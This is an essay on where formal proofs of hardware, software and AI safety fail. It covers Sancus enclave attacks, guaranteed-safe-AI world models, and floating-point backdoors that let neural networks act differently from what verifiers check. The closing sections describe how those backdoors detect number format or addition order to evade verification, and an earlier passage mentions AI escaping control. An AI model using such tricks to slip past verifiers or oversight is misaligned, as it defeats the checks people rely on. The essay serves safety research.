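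ALVIE learns four automata for an enclave T that holds a secret bit. Two describe how T behaves with the secrets 0 and 1 against a basic attacker, who can start the enclave, read the timer, and inspect registers and unprotected memory. The other two describe its behaviour against an advanced attacker, who can also interrupt the enclave and try to re-enter it improperly. ALVIE then checks whether

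T(0) and T(1) look the same to the basic attacker implies that they look the same to the advanced attacker.

The 2020 theorem implies this form of noninterference for secrets. If the check fails, ALVIE produces a program that reproduces the attack.

The test enclaves carried out the same two steps in an order that depended on the secret. One enclave writes 42 to unprotected memory and then does nothing for a cycle if the secret is 0, or does nothing first and then writes 42 if the secret is 1. Both versions take the same time and leave 42 in memory, so the basic attacker learns nothing. The advanced attacker interrupts during the first step. The handler starts at the same moment either way, but it finds 42 in memory if the secret is 0 and the old value if the secret is 1. ALVIE thus rediscovered that enclaves could access unprotected memory.

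ALVIE found six of the seven known mismatches in the original circuit. It missed the one about multiple enclaves because its list of actions included no way to create a second enclave. The search did not cover attacks that relied on attacker capabilities missing from the original model. A longer run would not have found the memory-bus leak, because no action started a direct memory transfer and no observation recorded a delayed one. ALVIE does not need a handwritten model of the processor, but a person still has to specify what an attacker can do and observe.

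Within those limits, the results are statistical. ALVIE compares each automaton with the simulated circuit on random sequences of actions, using 530 sequences in the first round at the team's settings. At these settings, there is at least a 96 per cent probability that the final check has at least a 96 per cent chance of being free of error. These figures depend on how ALVIE samples the sequences. An attacker does not choose actions at random, and a successful attack may need a sequence that the sampling rarely produces.

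ALVIE also confirmed, with the same qualification, that the patches for the six mismatches worked and that later changes had not undone them. It found two new mismatches on the fully patched circuit. An enclave could reset the processor, either with an explicit instruction or by trying to access unprotected memory. Suppose the enclave resets the processor at once if the secret is 0, and after a 1-cycle delay if it is 1. An interrupt timed for the first step then reaches its handler only if the secret is 1, because otherwise the processor has already reset.

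In the formal model, an illegal access raises an exception instead of resetting the processor, and the exception passes control to a handler that the attacker has written. Busi, Focardi and Luccio observed that making the circuit do the same would restore the theorem but make some enclaves less secure. The basic attacker could observe the exception directly, so those enclaves would leak even without interrupts, and the theorem would hold because interrupts would reveal nothing further. Ignoring illegal accesses would protect more enclaves, but it would depart from the model and need a new proof.

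### An error in the theorem

Busi, Degano and colleagues (2024), in *Exceptions Prove the Rule*, then found that the model's own treatment of exceptions was flawed. Consider an enclave that branches on a secret:

    if secret = 0 then go to Z
    do nothing                               1 cycle
    do nothing                               1 cycle
    write a register to public memory        4 cycles
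    Z: copy private data to public memory    6 cycles

Enclaves may not write to public memory, so both paths cause an exception. In the 2020 model, the exception takes effect when the offending instruction ends. This is 6 cycles after the branch whether the secret is 0 or not (1 + 1 + 4 if it is not), so an attacker without interrupts sees the same exception at the same time.

Now suppose an interrupt arrives immediately after the branch. If the secret is not 0, the processor finishes a 1-cycle instruction and starts the interrupt handler before any exception has occurred. If the secret is 0, the processor must first finish the 6-cycle copy, which causes an exception. The exception cancels the waiting interrupt, and the exception handler runs instead. By seeing which handler runs, the attacker learns whether the secret is 0.

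Two enclaves that differ only in this secret are therefore equivalent in H but not in L, which contradicts the theorem. The procedure in the proof was supposed to construct an attacker who could distinguish the two enclaves without interrupts, but no such attacker exists. The earlier attacks had exploited differences between the model and the circuit, or powers that the model did not give the attacker, so the theorem could still have been true of the model. This attack showed that it was false even there, and it also worked on the published circuit.

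The correction is to make an exception take effect when the offending instruction starts. The circuit cannot easily do that, because it detects the illegal access only while carrying out the instruction. Busi, Degano and colleagues therefore propose a fixed delay of 6 cycles from the start of the instruction to the exception handler, using the padding that Sancus_V already has:

| Cycles after the branch | Secret is not 0 | Secret is 0 |
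|---|---|---|
| Offending instruction starts | 2 | 0 |
| Offending instruction ends | 6 | 6 |
| Exception handler starts, original rule | 6 | 6 |
| Exception handler starts, padded rule | 8 | 6 |

After the correction, this enclave still leaks its secret, and even an attacker who cannot use interrupts can now detect it by measuring a difference of two cycles. The enclaves are no longer equivalent in H, so they no longer contradict the theorem. A programmer who checks the enclave without considering interrupts will see the leak and can fix it.

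Busi, Degano and colleagues argue that the proof needs only small changes, but they also call for computer-checked proofs. A proof checker without bugs would have rejected the 2020 proof because its theorem was false, but it would not have found the 7-cycle instruction or the memory-bus leak.

### Bugs in verified distributed systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in software. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), they looked for bugs in IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi, three projects with machine-checked proofs about programs that run on several computers and must keep their data consistent. They found 16:

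| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the verified part to the operating system and network | 11 |
| Specifications | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

One of the bugs in Chapar arose because a network can deliver the same packet twice. The verified part relied on this not happening, and the unverified code did not remove duplicates, so the data could become inconsistent.

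The zero in the last row is strong evidence for the value of the proofs. Protocol errors are hard to find by testing because they often depend on rare combinations of delayed messages and crashed machines. The study cannot rule out such errors, but the researchers looked for bugs throughout these systems and found them only in the parts that the proofs assumed were correct.

The evidence from Sancus_V is more mixed. Its handwritten proof contained an error but led the designers to reject insecure ways of saving registers and accessing memory. According to Busi, Noorman and colleagues, every earlier implementation that allowed interrupts in enclaves was open to side-channel attacks. None of the later attacks showed that waiting before and after the interrupt handler was the wrong way to hide an instruction's duration. The waiting failed in two cases because instructions took longer than the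 model allowed, and patches to the circuit corrected both mismatches.

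## Proposals to prove AI safe against a world model, 2023 to 2026

The proofs described so far concern machines and the programs that run on them. Some AI researchers want to go further and prove that an AI system's actions will have no unacceptable effects outside the computer. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework for such proofs. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent AI researchers, co-wrote the paper. David Dalrymple directed the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government research funder.

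Proponents argue that testing alone cannot give enough assurance about powerful AI systems. For instance, OpenAI examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safety measures within a day. Testing also relies on later conditions being like those of the tests, whereas widespread use of AI will itself create new conditions.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

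The framework has three components. A world model predicts how the environment responds to the AI's actions, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces the guarantee. If W is the set of world models that the designers consider possible, a typical guarantee has the form

for every model w in W: the probability that the AI violates the specification in w is at most p.

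A proof that the AI never violates the specification is the case p = 0. The AI can be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier can check the actions the AI proposes.

Without a world model, one can prove only properties of the AI's outputs, such as that a robot never orders its motors to exceed a certain speed. To prove that the robot never hurts anyone, one needs a model of what happens after the order. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the world model to include all potential future effects of the AI and its environment that are relevant to the specification, and to over-approximate them if feasible.

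Suppose a household robot moves at 0.5 metres per second and takes 0.2 seconds to stop. The specification is that it never touches a person while it is moving. The world model lets people walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second, and makes no attempt to predict where they will go. The gap between robot and person can then shrink by at most

(0.5 + 2) × 0.2 = 0.5 metres

while the robot stops. If the robot starts to brake whenever someone comes within a metre, it meets the specification however people choose to walk. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to treat human behaviour in this way, as a set of possibilities that the proof must cover, because they doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both accurate and understandable.

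The example also shows why they say a world model need not be complete. This one leaves out people's intentions and the colour of the furniture, neither of which affects the result. A wet floor would affect it by making the robot take longer to stop, and so would a glass door that confuses the robot's sensors. In either case, the robot might hit someone even though the proof remained correct.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of obtaining a world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

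| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions about the world left implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | Causal models learned by machine and tested against models that people have written |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models verified as sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
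| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

One system can combine several levels, with a strict model of its own sensors and a looser one of society. The limit on motor commands belongs at level 5, because no fact about the outside world could make the theorem misleading. Few properties people want from an AI system are this independent of the outside world. Engineers can write world models by hand for aircraft controllers, but for an economy or an ecosystem, Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to do most of the modeling.

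They also want the model to include a measure of its own uncertainty. In their simplest example, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the proof covers n steps. The AI then meets the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million, but 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand. However, ε has to come from outside the proof. If designers leave an effect out of the model because they have never heard of it, their estimate of ε is likely to leave it out too.

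### Proofs that start from the hardware

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two members of the group, had made a 2023 proposal that directly addresses failures like Rowhammer. As Dalrymple and colleagues describe it, engineers would first build simple sensors, memory devices and processors, each with a physics-based proof that it meets its specification. The design would include a protocol guaranteed to reveal failure or tampering. Engineers would then combine these parts into larger systems, whose proofs would rely on the proofs of the parts. Where possible, ordinary verified programs would replace neural networks.

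This is the right response to a proof that assumes its hardware works correctly, but it needs physical models that do not yet exist for some parts. A proof that a memory chip keeps its data would have to account for disturbance between rows. Mutlu showed that existing device models do not predict this disturbance reliably.

The proposal's more modest products look easier. They include computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time. Dalrymple and colleagues say these would be useful even if the most ambitious proposals failed. Each proof would mostly have to describe a device that engineers have designed and can simplify to make the proof easier. Restricting where a chip works would still depend on a trustworthy signal of its location.

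### What cheap proofs change

In 2024 the verifier was a serious obstacle because even simple properties of software took scarce experts a long time to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to take over much of this work, and for ordinary programs it now has. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its AI model, Claude, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal methods company. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), compared with more than a million for seL4.

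The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Anthropic turned existing fuzz tests into theorems that the test program exits normally on every input below a certain size. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, far too many to test.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the conditions in the theorems. Each of them leaves something outside the guarantee:

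| What the theorems cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|
| 239 entry points to the libraries | Code that those entry points never reach |
| Inputs under 64 megabytes | Larger inputs |
| Single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V | Programs with several threads, and versions for Intel or Arm processors |
| A model of Linux and a fixed amount of memory | A real system that behaves differently from the model |
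| Crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions | Wrong results that trigger none of these, and leaks through timing |

The work took a few weeks, and Claude also patched bugs it found. Anthropic is publishing proofs for the programs that needed no changes, along with specifications it could not prove, so others can check them. A Spectre attack would not contradict these theorems, because they don't cover secrecy. A Rowhammer bit flip could crash one of the programs, because the proof assumes that memory keeps what the program stores.

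Other work is extending such proofs to more common processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof about a complete 64-bit Linux program for x86, the instruction set of Intel and AMD processors. x86 is harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used. Because the proof is about the compiled program, it does not depend on the compiler being correct.

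AI can write such proofs without anyone having to trust it. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects it and the model tries again. Checkers can have bugs, as a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean showed, but a checker is a small program that many people can examine.

A world model has no equivalent of a proof checker, because a model can be free of contradictions and still omit a cause. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a related shift in software, where the bottleneck moves to specifying the system, modelling it and choosing assumptions as proofs become easier to produce. In their example, Claude formalised the code of a software toolkit and produced 16 fixes for it from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs,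 but say it does not establish that the code is correct.

Making proofs easier to produce can still improve a model indirectly. A failed proof revealed a mistake in Granite's leakage contract, and with AI a designer could attempt many more such proofs. But that proof could fail only because the circuit it covered already contained the effect.

Protecting a program from outside interference is also easier than preventing it from harming other systems. A proof that a program never crashes requires a model of the program and its inputs, but a proof that an AI agent with internet access never breaks anyone else's system would also require models of those systems, including their undiscovered bugs. For example, a series of requests that is harmless to one version of a database might corrupt the data in another. If proofs became easy to produce, developers could reduce this danger by using them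 to remove bugs from the databases.

### Whether the physical world can be modelled

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues against the framework. He maintains Hypothesis, a widely used software testing tool, and supports formal verification as one method among several. He objects that a world model moves the problem without solving it, because someone must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the effort asking directly what could go wrong and why.

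He also argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools to reason about usefully. This counts against proofs about the network itself, but less against proofs about a system that checks each proposed action before carrying it out, as the robot's braking rule does, because those proofs treat the network as a black box.

The dispute is clearest over machines that make DNA. According to Hatfield-Dodds, Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that these machines should have to prove that the DNA they produce is safe for humans. He thinks this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since nobody knows what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Dalrymple and colleagues make two different suggestions on the subject. One is a machine that provably cannot produce certain pathogens. In a simple version,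 a committee supplies a list L of forbidden sequences, and the theorem is

if the machine produces a sequence s, then s contains no member of L.

Proving this requires a model of the machine and its software, but not of the human body. The proof does not cover dangerous sequences missing from the list. The other suggestion is an AI system that verifies that the risk of harmful uses of a given sequence stays below a conservative limit. This requires a world model of how molecular structures relate to disease, and Hatfield-Dodds's objection applies fully. The first theorem is much more achievable because the people who write the list handle the biology.

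One reply to the general objection is that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday matter. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the gaps in current theories, such as how gravity behaves at the quantum scale, to be irrelevant to present AI systems. A specification could also forbid an AI from creating conditions in which the known laws might fail. They concede that physics alone is not enough, since whether a molecule is toxic, for example, depends on the state of human cells, which has to be observed.

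The hardware record supports this concession. None of the failures described so far depended on unknown physics. Physicists have known for decades the laws by which charge leaks between memory rows and light blinds a photodiode. The models failed because their designers had left these effects out, so a complete theory of physics would not by itself have prevented the failures.

Nor does a proof about a physical system always require an enormous simulation. Take a 1-kilogram weight on a spring with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre. If no other force acts along the spring, the energy

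½ × mass × speed² + ½ × stiffness × displacement²

never changes. Pull the weight 10 centimetres from its resting point and let go, and it will never move further away than that, however long one waits. The proof takes one line and covers all future time. Leaving out friction does no harm, because friction only makes the swing smaller. But suppose that something pushes the weight back and forth in time with its motion, with a force of at most a tenth of a newton. The spring at full stretch pulls a hundred times as hard, yet without friction the push adds about 5 millimetres to the swing every second. In 20 seconds the swing doubles. The size of an omitted effect is therefore a poor guide to whether it matters.

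Engineers can make this problem easier by choosing systems they know how to verify. They could add a mechanical stop to the spring, for example, so that the weight could not travel past it as long as the stop held. They can make similar choices for a processor or a laboratory machine, but they cannot redesign the human body to make an AI assistant's medical advice easier to verify.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if advanced AI could escape human control by reliably carrying out complicated plans, as some fear, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But the AI might have a model that people could not inspect, or it might cause harm without an accurate model. People who attack memory chips, for example, can try many access patterns and see which bits flip, without working out the physics of read disturbance.

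Their second reply is that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage, because regulators and the public can dispute an assumption only if they can see it. Users of seL4, for example, can read that its proofs do not cover side channels. But this helps only with assumptions that somebody has noticed. For decades, proofs about memory relied on cells not disturbing one another, and few people would have thought to write that down.

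A proof may also fail to describe the machine that is actually running. Someone who uses an AI system over the internet cannot inspect it and would have to rely on evidence from its hardware. Researchers used DDRop, the attack that drops writes to memory, to forge this kind of evidence for Intel's protected virtual machines.

### How far the comparison with hardware carries

Many of the hardware failures concerned secrecy, which is unusually fragile because noninterference doesn't tolerate even small errors. The slow leak that remained on one of seL4's processors was enough to reveal a key. The robot's specification has a margin for error, since the robot brakes at a distance of one metre, although the proof requires only half a metre. Someone running at 4 metres per second violates the world model's assumption but closes the gap by only 0.9 metres, and the robot still stops in time. A verifier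 who knows the maximum size of a model's errors can allow for them without knowing their causes, as engineers do with safety margins in bridges and aircraft.

Some AI safety properties leave little margin for error. A rule that an AI must not send messages out of a sealed computer restricts the flow of information, so every covert channel from Lampson's onward threatens it. A rule that nobody may ever produce a certain pathogen fails the first time someone does. The hardware cases are a fair guide to how much damage a small omission can do to properties like these, but they overstate the danger for properties with a wide margin.

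The comparison also depends on whether anyone is trying to make the model fail. Most of the hardware failures needed an attacker. Memory errors from natural causes are rare and usually do little damage unless someone has written a program to exploit them, as in the attack on the Java virtual machine. A world model with a few gaps might serve well for years if no one tried to exploit them, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people and other AI systems will often try to defeat an AI's safety measures.

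The AI itself can also find gaps in the world model, without any hostile intent. Suppose a planner considers a million plans and its world model predicts that all of them are safe, but ten are dangerous because they cross a floor too weak to hold the robot, and the model does not represent floor strength. A planner that chose at random would pick a dangerous plan once in 100,000 attempts on average. But if the short cut across the floor makes those ten plans the fastest, a planner that looks for the fastest plan will choose one of them every time. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the corresponding problem for specifications, in which a measure of harm that works well in normal situations stops working once an AI optimises for it. The (1 − ε)ⁿ calculation is therefore safe only if ε allows for how the AI selects its actions. An average error rate measured on ordinary behaviour could be far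 too low.

In another respect, the problem is harder than in the hardware cases. A chip's manufacturer has a complete description of the circuit, even if it keeps that description secret. The Granite team could prove its theorem about timing because it had such a description of its own core. Nobody has a comparable description of a household or a city. A chip also stays much the same after it leaves the factory, apart from wear and updates to its internal software, whereas people adjust to the machines around them. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them. A world model based on how people drove before the cars arrived would then become less accurate, even if the cars' software never changed.

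## How a world model built by AI can miss a cause

An AI can learn a world model from data or write one as a program. Either way, the model may leave out a real cause, and a correct proof about the model can then be misleading about the real system. A model can miss a cause in at least five ways. Researchers have seen some of them in AI-built models, while the evidence for others comes from models that people built.

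### A pump and a pressure line

Suppose pump A and line B in a factory draw on the same water main, and each unit of flow through the pump lowers the pressure in the line by 2 per cent. Nobody has noticed, because the operators have never run the pump above 3 units. In the factory's logs, the pressure in B is always between 0 and 6 per cent below normal. An AI learns a world model from these logs and treats the drop as random noise in that range that depends on nothing else.

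The specification requires the pressure in B to stay less than 10 per cent below normal. In the model, no plan can lower the pressure by more than 6 per cent, so the proof takes one line. A planner then looks for the fastest way to fill a tank and runs the pump at 20 units.

| Flow in pump A | Drop in line B, model | Drop in line B, reality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 6% | 2% |
| 3 | 0 to 6% | 6% |
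| 5 | 0 to 6% | 10% |
| 20 | 0 to 6% | 40% |

The model is an over-approximation only up to a flow of 3, where it allows the real drop as well as others, and nothing in the model marks that limit.

The AI could have missed the link for several reasons, and the planner made the omission worse. In this table, direct evidence means evidence from models that an AI learned or wrote:

| What goes wrong | In the factory | Evidence |
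|---|---|---|
| The model's variables cannot express the effect | The logs record the pump only as on or off | Direct, though people chose the variables |
| The data never provoke the effect | The pump has never run above 3 units | Direct, but not about particular causes |
| Training rewards average accuracy | One pressure reading hardly affects the total error | Direct, from small models |
| The AI copies a description that omits the effect | The manual does not mention the shared main | Mostly by analogy |
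| A planner searches for actions that look good in the model | The fastest plan runs the pump at 20 units | Direct, with more detailed examples by analogy |

### Variables that cannot express the effect

If the logs record pump A only as on or off, the AI might learn that the pressure in B is lower when the pump is on, but its model would make the same prediction for a flow of 3 as for a flow of 20. More data of the same kind would not help, because it would not include the flow.

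Control engineers met this problem in adaptive controllers, which learn to steer a system, such as a motor or an aircraft, without knowing its exact properties in advance. The designers assume that a formula of a certain form describes the system, and the controller adjusts its own settings as it runs. By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proved that several of these controllers were stable, meaning that their errors could not grow without limit. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed that the proofs depended on an assumption that physical systems do not meet.

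The assumption is about how far a system's output lags behind a fast-changing input. If the input to the simplest kind of system rises and falls regularly, the output follows at most a quarter of a cycle late. Real systems also have faster responses that add to the lag, but engineers usually leave them out to keep the formula simple. If the total lag reaches half a cycle, a correction meant to reduce the error comes so late that it increases the error instead.

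In an earlier version of the paper, Rohrs and colleagues (1983) simulated a system with one main response and two that died away 15 times faster. The controller's formula had room only for the main one. With the controller's starting settings, the lag reached half a cycle at 16.1 radians per second, or about 2.6 cycles per second. The results depended on what they fed in:

| Command | Disturbance | Result |
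|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | None | No instability seen |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | Seems to settle, then becomes unstable |
| 0 | 3 | Settles for a long time, then becomes unstable |

The last two failures have a different mechanism. The controller changes each setting at a rate proportional to the error multiplied by a measured signal, and a disturbance appears in both. If the error contains *a* sin *ωt* and the signal contains *c* sin *ωt*, their product averages *ac*/2. The setting therefore drifts steadily in one direction, however small *a* and *c* are. The output appears stable until the setting reaches a value where the responses left out of the model make the system unstable. Halving the disturbance halves both *a* and *c*, so the failure takes about four times as long to occur.

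This evidence comes from simulations. Rohrs and colleagues made the signal in the first run large so that the failure would appear in a reasonable time. By 1985 they acknowledged that commands with enough variety might keep such a controller stable, though perhaps only against extremely small modelling errors. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues later gave a solution, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, for linear systems whose internal states the controller can measure.

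People had set the form of the controller's formula, so the case is only an analogy for models that AI builds. The analogy is close, though, because the proofs covered a system that learned while it ran.

The way people encode training data can also limit what a model learns. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on 10 million simulated records of planets orbiting stars to predict each planet's next position. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval a separate code. The codes started out random, so those for neighbouring intervals were initially no more alike than those for distant ones.

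Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the trained network and found that its codes for positions were only roughly in order. The best linear prediction of a position from its code had an R² of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect fit. A circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds. Gravity depends on the distance between two bodies, and the network could not calculate distances reliably without an accurate map of positions. In smaller experiments, using fewer intervals produced a much better map, and entering the coordinates as ordinary numbers removed the need to learn one.

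### Data in which the effect never appears

The factory's logs contain a trace of the link between pump A and line B, but they could have lacked one. Suppose a valve in the main begins to close only when the flow exceeds 5 units. No method could learn this from logs that cover flows only up to 3 units, and running the pump at 20 to find out would cause the accident.

In the system that Rohrs and colleagues simulated, ordinary use can hide the effect of two responses that the simple formula omits. For a slow input of 1 radian per second, they change the size of the output by only 0.4 per cent and delay it by about 2 per cent of a cycle. At 16.1 radians per second, they cut the output by more than half and delay it by over a quarter of a cycle. An engineer who tested only slow commands would find that the formula fitted very well.

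A model learned from a computer's behaviour can miss effects in the same way. Ordinary programs rarely access one row of memory often enough to disturb neighbouring rows, so a model learned from those programs would probably show memory cells changing only when a program writes to them. Even a deliberate search covers only the actions its designer included, which is why ALVIE missed the memory-bus leak in Sancus.

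Simulated training data can leave out a cause entirely. Vafa and colleagues left the planets' pull on one another out of their simulation because it is much weaker than the star's pull. This was reasonable for their experiment, but no network, however large, could learn about that pull from any amount of their data. In the real solar system the pull is measurable. Astronomers discovered Neptune in 1846 because it made Uranus stray from its predicted path.

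Learned world models tend to fail outside their training data. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed the field in *World Models* and reported that most existing systems generalised poorly and behaved much worse in unfamiliar environments. Their review is direct evidence of the general problem, but it does not show which causes the models had missed. Delgrange (2026) gives an imagined example of a missed cause in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*. A delivery robot trains mainly in the central corridor of a warehouse, then finds a short cut it has rarely visited. Its world model predicts that the short cut is safe, because the robot has never met the forklifts that use it.

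### Training that rewards average accuracy

An AI can also overlook a cause that is present in the data. Training usually reduces a model's average error over everything it predicts. Suppose the factory model predicts 200 readings, with errors of about the same size on each. Learning how pump A affects line B could at best remove the error on one reading and lower the average by half a per cent. A training method that favours simple models might leave out the link because the improvement is so small.

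By the usual measure, Vafa and colleagues' orbit network was excellent, with an R² above 0.9999 on records it had not seen in training. To test whether it had learned gravity, the team trained it further on 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, but it then predicted the rest poorly.

The researchers then trained the network on the strength of the gravitational force in 10,000 solar systems and tested it on five new samples. For each sample, a program searched for a formula that matched the network's answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for every sample, and three of the five did not include the distance. When the researchers repeated the test with a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law each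 time.

The five formulas mean little, because this kind of search returns an odd formula whenever the answers follow no simple law. The important result is that the network's answers followed no single law, even though it predicted positions almost perfectly.

Vafa and colleagues took a network that had learned to predict the next move in the board game Othello and trained it further to reconstruct the board from the list of moves so far. It often produced a wrong board on which exactly the same moves were legal as on the real one. This suggests that the original training preserved which moves were legal, but not always the full position. That training rewarded only the prediction of moves, so it did little to make the network distinguish between boards that allowed the same ones.

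Some world models for planning have this limitation by design. MuZero, a game-playing program, learns to predict only what helps it choose a move, such as the reward, and does not reconstruct its input. In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that such a model may omit facts that matter for safety but not for the task. If the factory model's only task were to predict how fast the tank fills, its training would not reward it for representing line B.

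Models that generate video can have a similar weakness, because a scene may look realistic and still be physically wrong. Zeng and colleagues found driving models that placed cars off the road, and one in which parked cars vanished from one frame to the next. A planner that relied on such a model might treat an occupied parking space as free.

Accuracy can even favour the model that lacks the cause. Liu and colleagues trained networks on plain coordinates, with some noise added, and varied how many past positions each network could see. Two positions are enough to apply Newton's laws, because together they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving. With a hundred positions, a network can instead fit an ellipse to the orbit and continue the curve, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton. Liu and colleagues measured how precisely each network's internal values encoded the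 force and the shape of the ellipse:

| Past positions | Force (R²) | Ellipse (R²) | Long-range predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | Less accurate |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | More accurate |

The longer record gave better predictions because fitting a whole curve averages out the noise. A developer who chose between these networks by accuracy would therefore pick the one that represents the force less precisely. That network would predict well as long as nothing disturbed the orbit. But if a rocket engine pushed the object onto a new path, most of the hundred positions would belong to an ellipse the object no longer followed. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a model of the underlying mechanism can make reliable predictions far outside its training data.

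They also point out that their method requires the researcher to know what to look for. They could check for gravitational force because Newton had already described it. The method would not reveal a cause that nobody suspects.

The networks in these experiments were small and learned only from orbits or games. A current large language model asked to simulate the solar system could write down Newton's law, which it learned from textbooks. The experiments are a better guide to how AI would model systems that no textbook describes, such as the pipes of a particular factory.

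### Descriptions copied from documents

An AI that writes a world model from what it has read may repeat the omissions in its sources. Delgrange's paper, a research agenda with no experiments, proposes a system in which a language model writes a world model as a program, based on instructions and a few observations. A verifier checks the program against a specification. The agent then acts and collects new observations, and the process repeats. In such a system, the verifier could find a plan that breaks the rules within the program, but not a cause that the program leaves out. To discover that cause, the agent would have to do something that provoked its effect and observe the result.

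Technical documents omit many effects by design. The manual for an instruction set architecture (ISA), for example, leaves out timing, so an AI that modeled a processor from the manual alone would leave out timing too.

People have made this kind of mistake with neural networks. Textbooks describe a network as additions and multiplications of real numbers, which have unlimited precision. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. Most programs for verifying networks prove theorems about the textbook version.

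A typical theorem is that no small change to an image, within a stated limit, will change the network's answer. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for counterexamples to such claims by the verifier MIPVerify. They darkened an image until the verifier only just accepted the claim. They then found the permitted change that brought the network closest to a different answer, and made tiny random adjustments until rounding errors changed its answer.

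They tried this with 32 images from each of two datasets on five software implementations of the same calculations. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that the verifier had ruled out. The fastest but least precise implementation accounted for 32 of the 82.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used the same gap to hide backdoors in networks. They relied on sums such as

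2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴.

The true answer to 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1, but a computer using 32-bit floating-point numbers gets 0, because that format keeps only 24 binary digits and 2²⁴ + 1 needs 25. With 64-bit numbers, the computer gets 1. A network can therefore use this calculation to detect which format it is running in and switch its behaviour. One such network classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly with 64-bit numbers and 0.11 per cent with 32-bit numbers.

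Other backdoors responded to the order in which the computer added numbers, since rounding makes the total depend on the order. The order varies with the hardware, the software and the number of images processed at once. On a graphics processor running the PyTorch library, one network misclassified almost every image when it received them one at a time but worked normally when it received ten at a time.

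Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. All of them missed the backdoor that depended on the number format and the most difficult of the three that depended on the order of addition. More precise arithmetic in the verifier would not solve the problem, because the verifier would still check an idealized network rather than the one that runs. The attacker must be able to design the network and know something about the computer that will run it. The most difficult backdoor also never activated in the eight environments the researchers tried, although some orders would trigger it.

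For networks that nobody has tampered with, the omission seems to matter much less. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) studied a formally verified program that certifies images as safe from small changes. The program does its own arithmetic exactly but assumes that the network does too. On three ordinary networks, Murray found false certificates only for changes between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, whereas users would normally ask about changes of 0.14 to 0.3. At those normal sizes, a search found no counterexample for any certified test image.

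Murray then altered a network that recognises handwritten digits by adding a million to every value in one layer and subtracting the effect in the next. In exact arithmetic the two steps almost cancel out. In floating-point arithmetic the large numbers leave fewer digits for the small ones, so the rounding errors grow about a millionfold. The network's accuracy fell only slightly, from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent. The program certified 9,549 images, and Murray found counterexamples for 24 of them at the normal size. Similar changes to two other networks produced 204 and 370 false certificates, or 2.5 and 7.9 per cent of those issued.

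The certifier could not distinguish the altered networks from the originals because its model left out rounding. Murray's fix keeps the original calculation and adds a proven limit on how far rounding can move the network's outputs. The limit could be proven because a published standard specifies how floating-point numbers behave. The new check rejected every certificate that a counterexample had refuted, and on most of the networks it certified only slightly fewer images.

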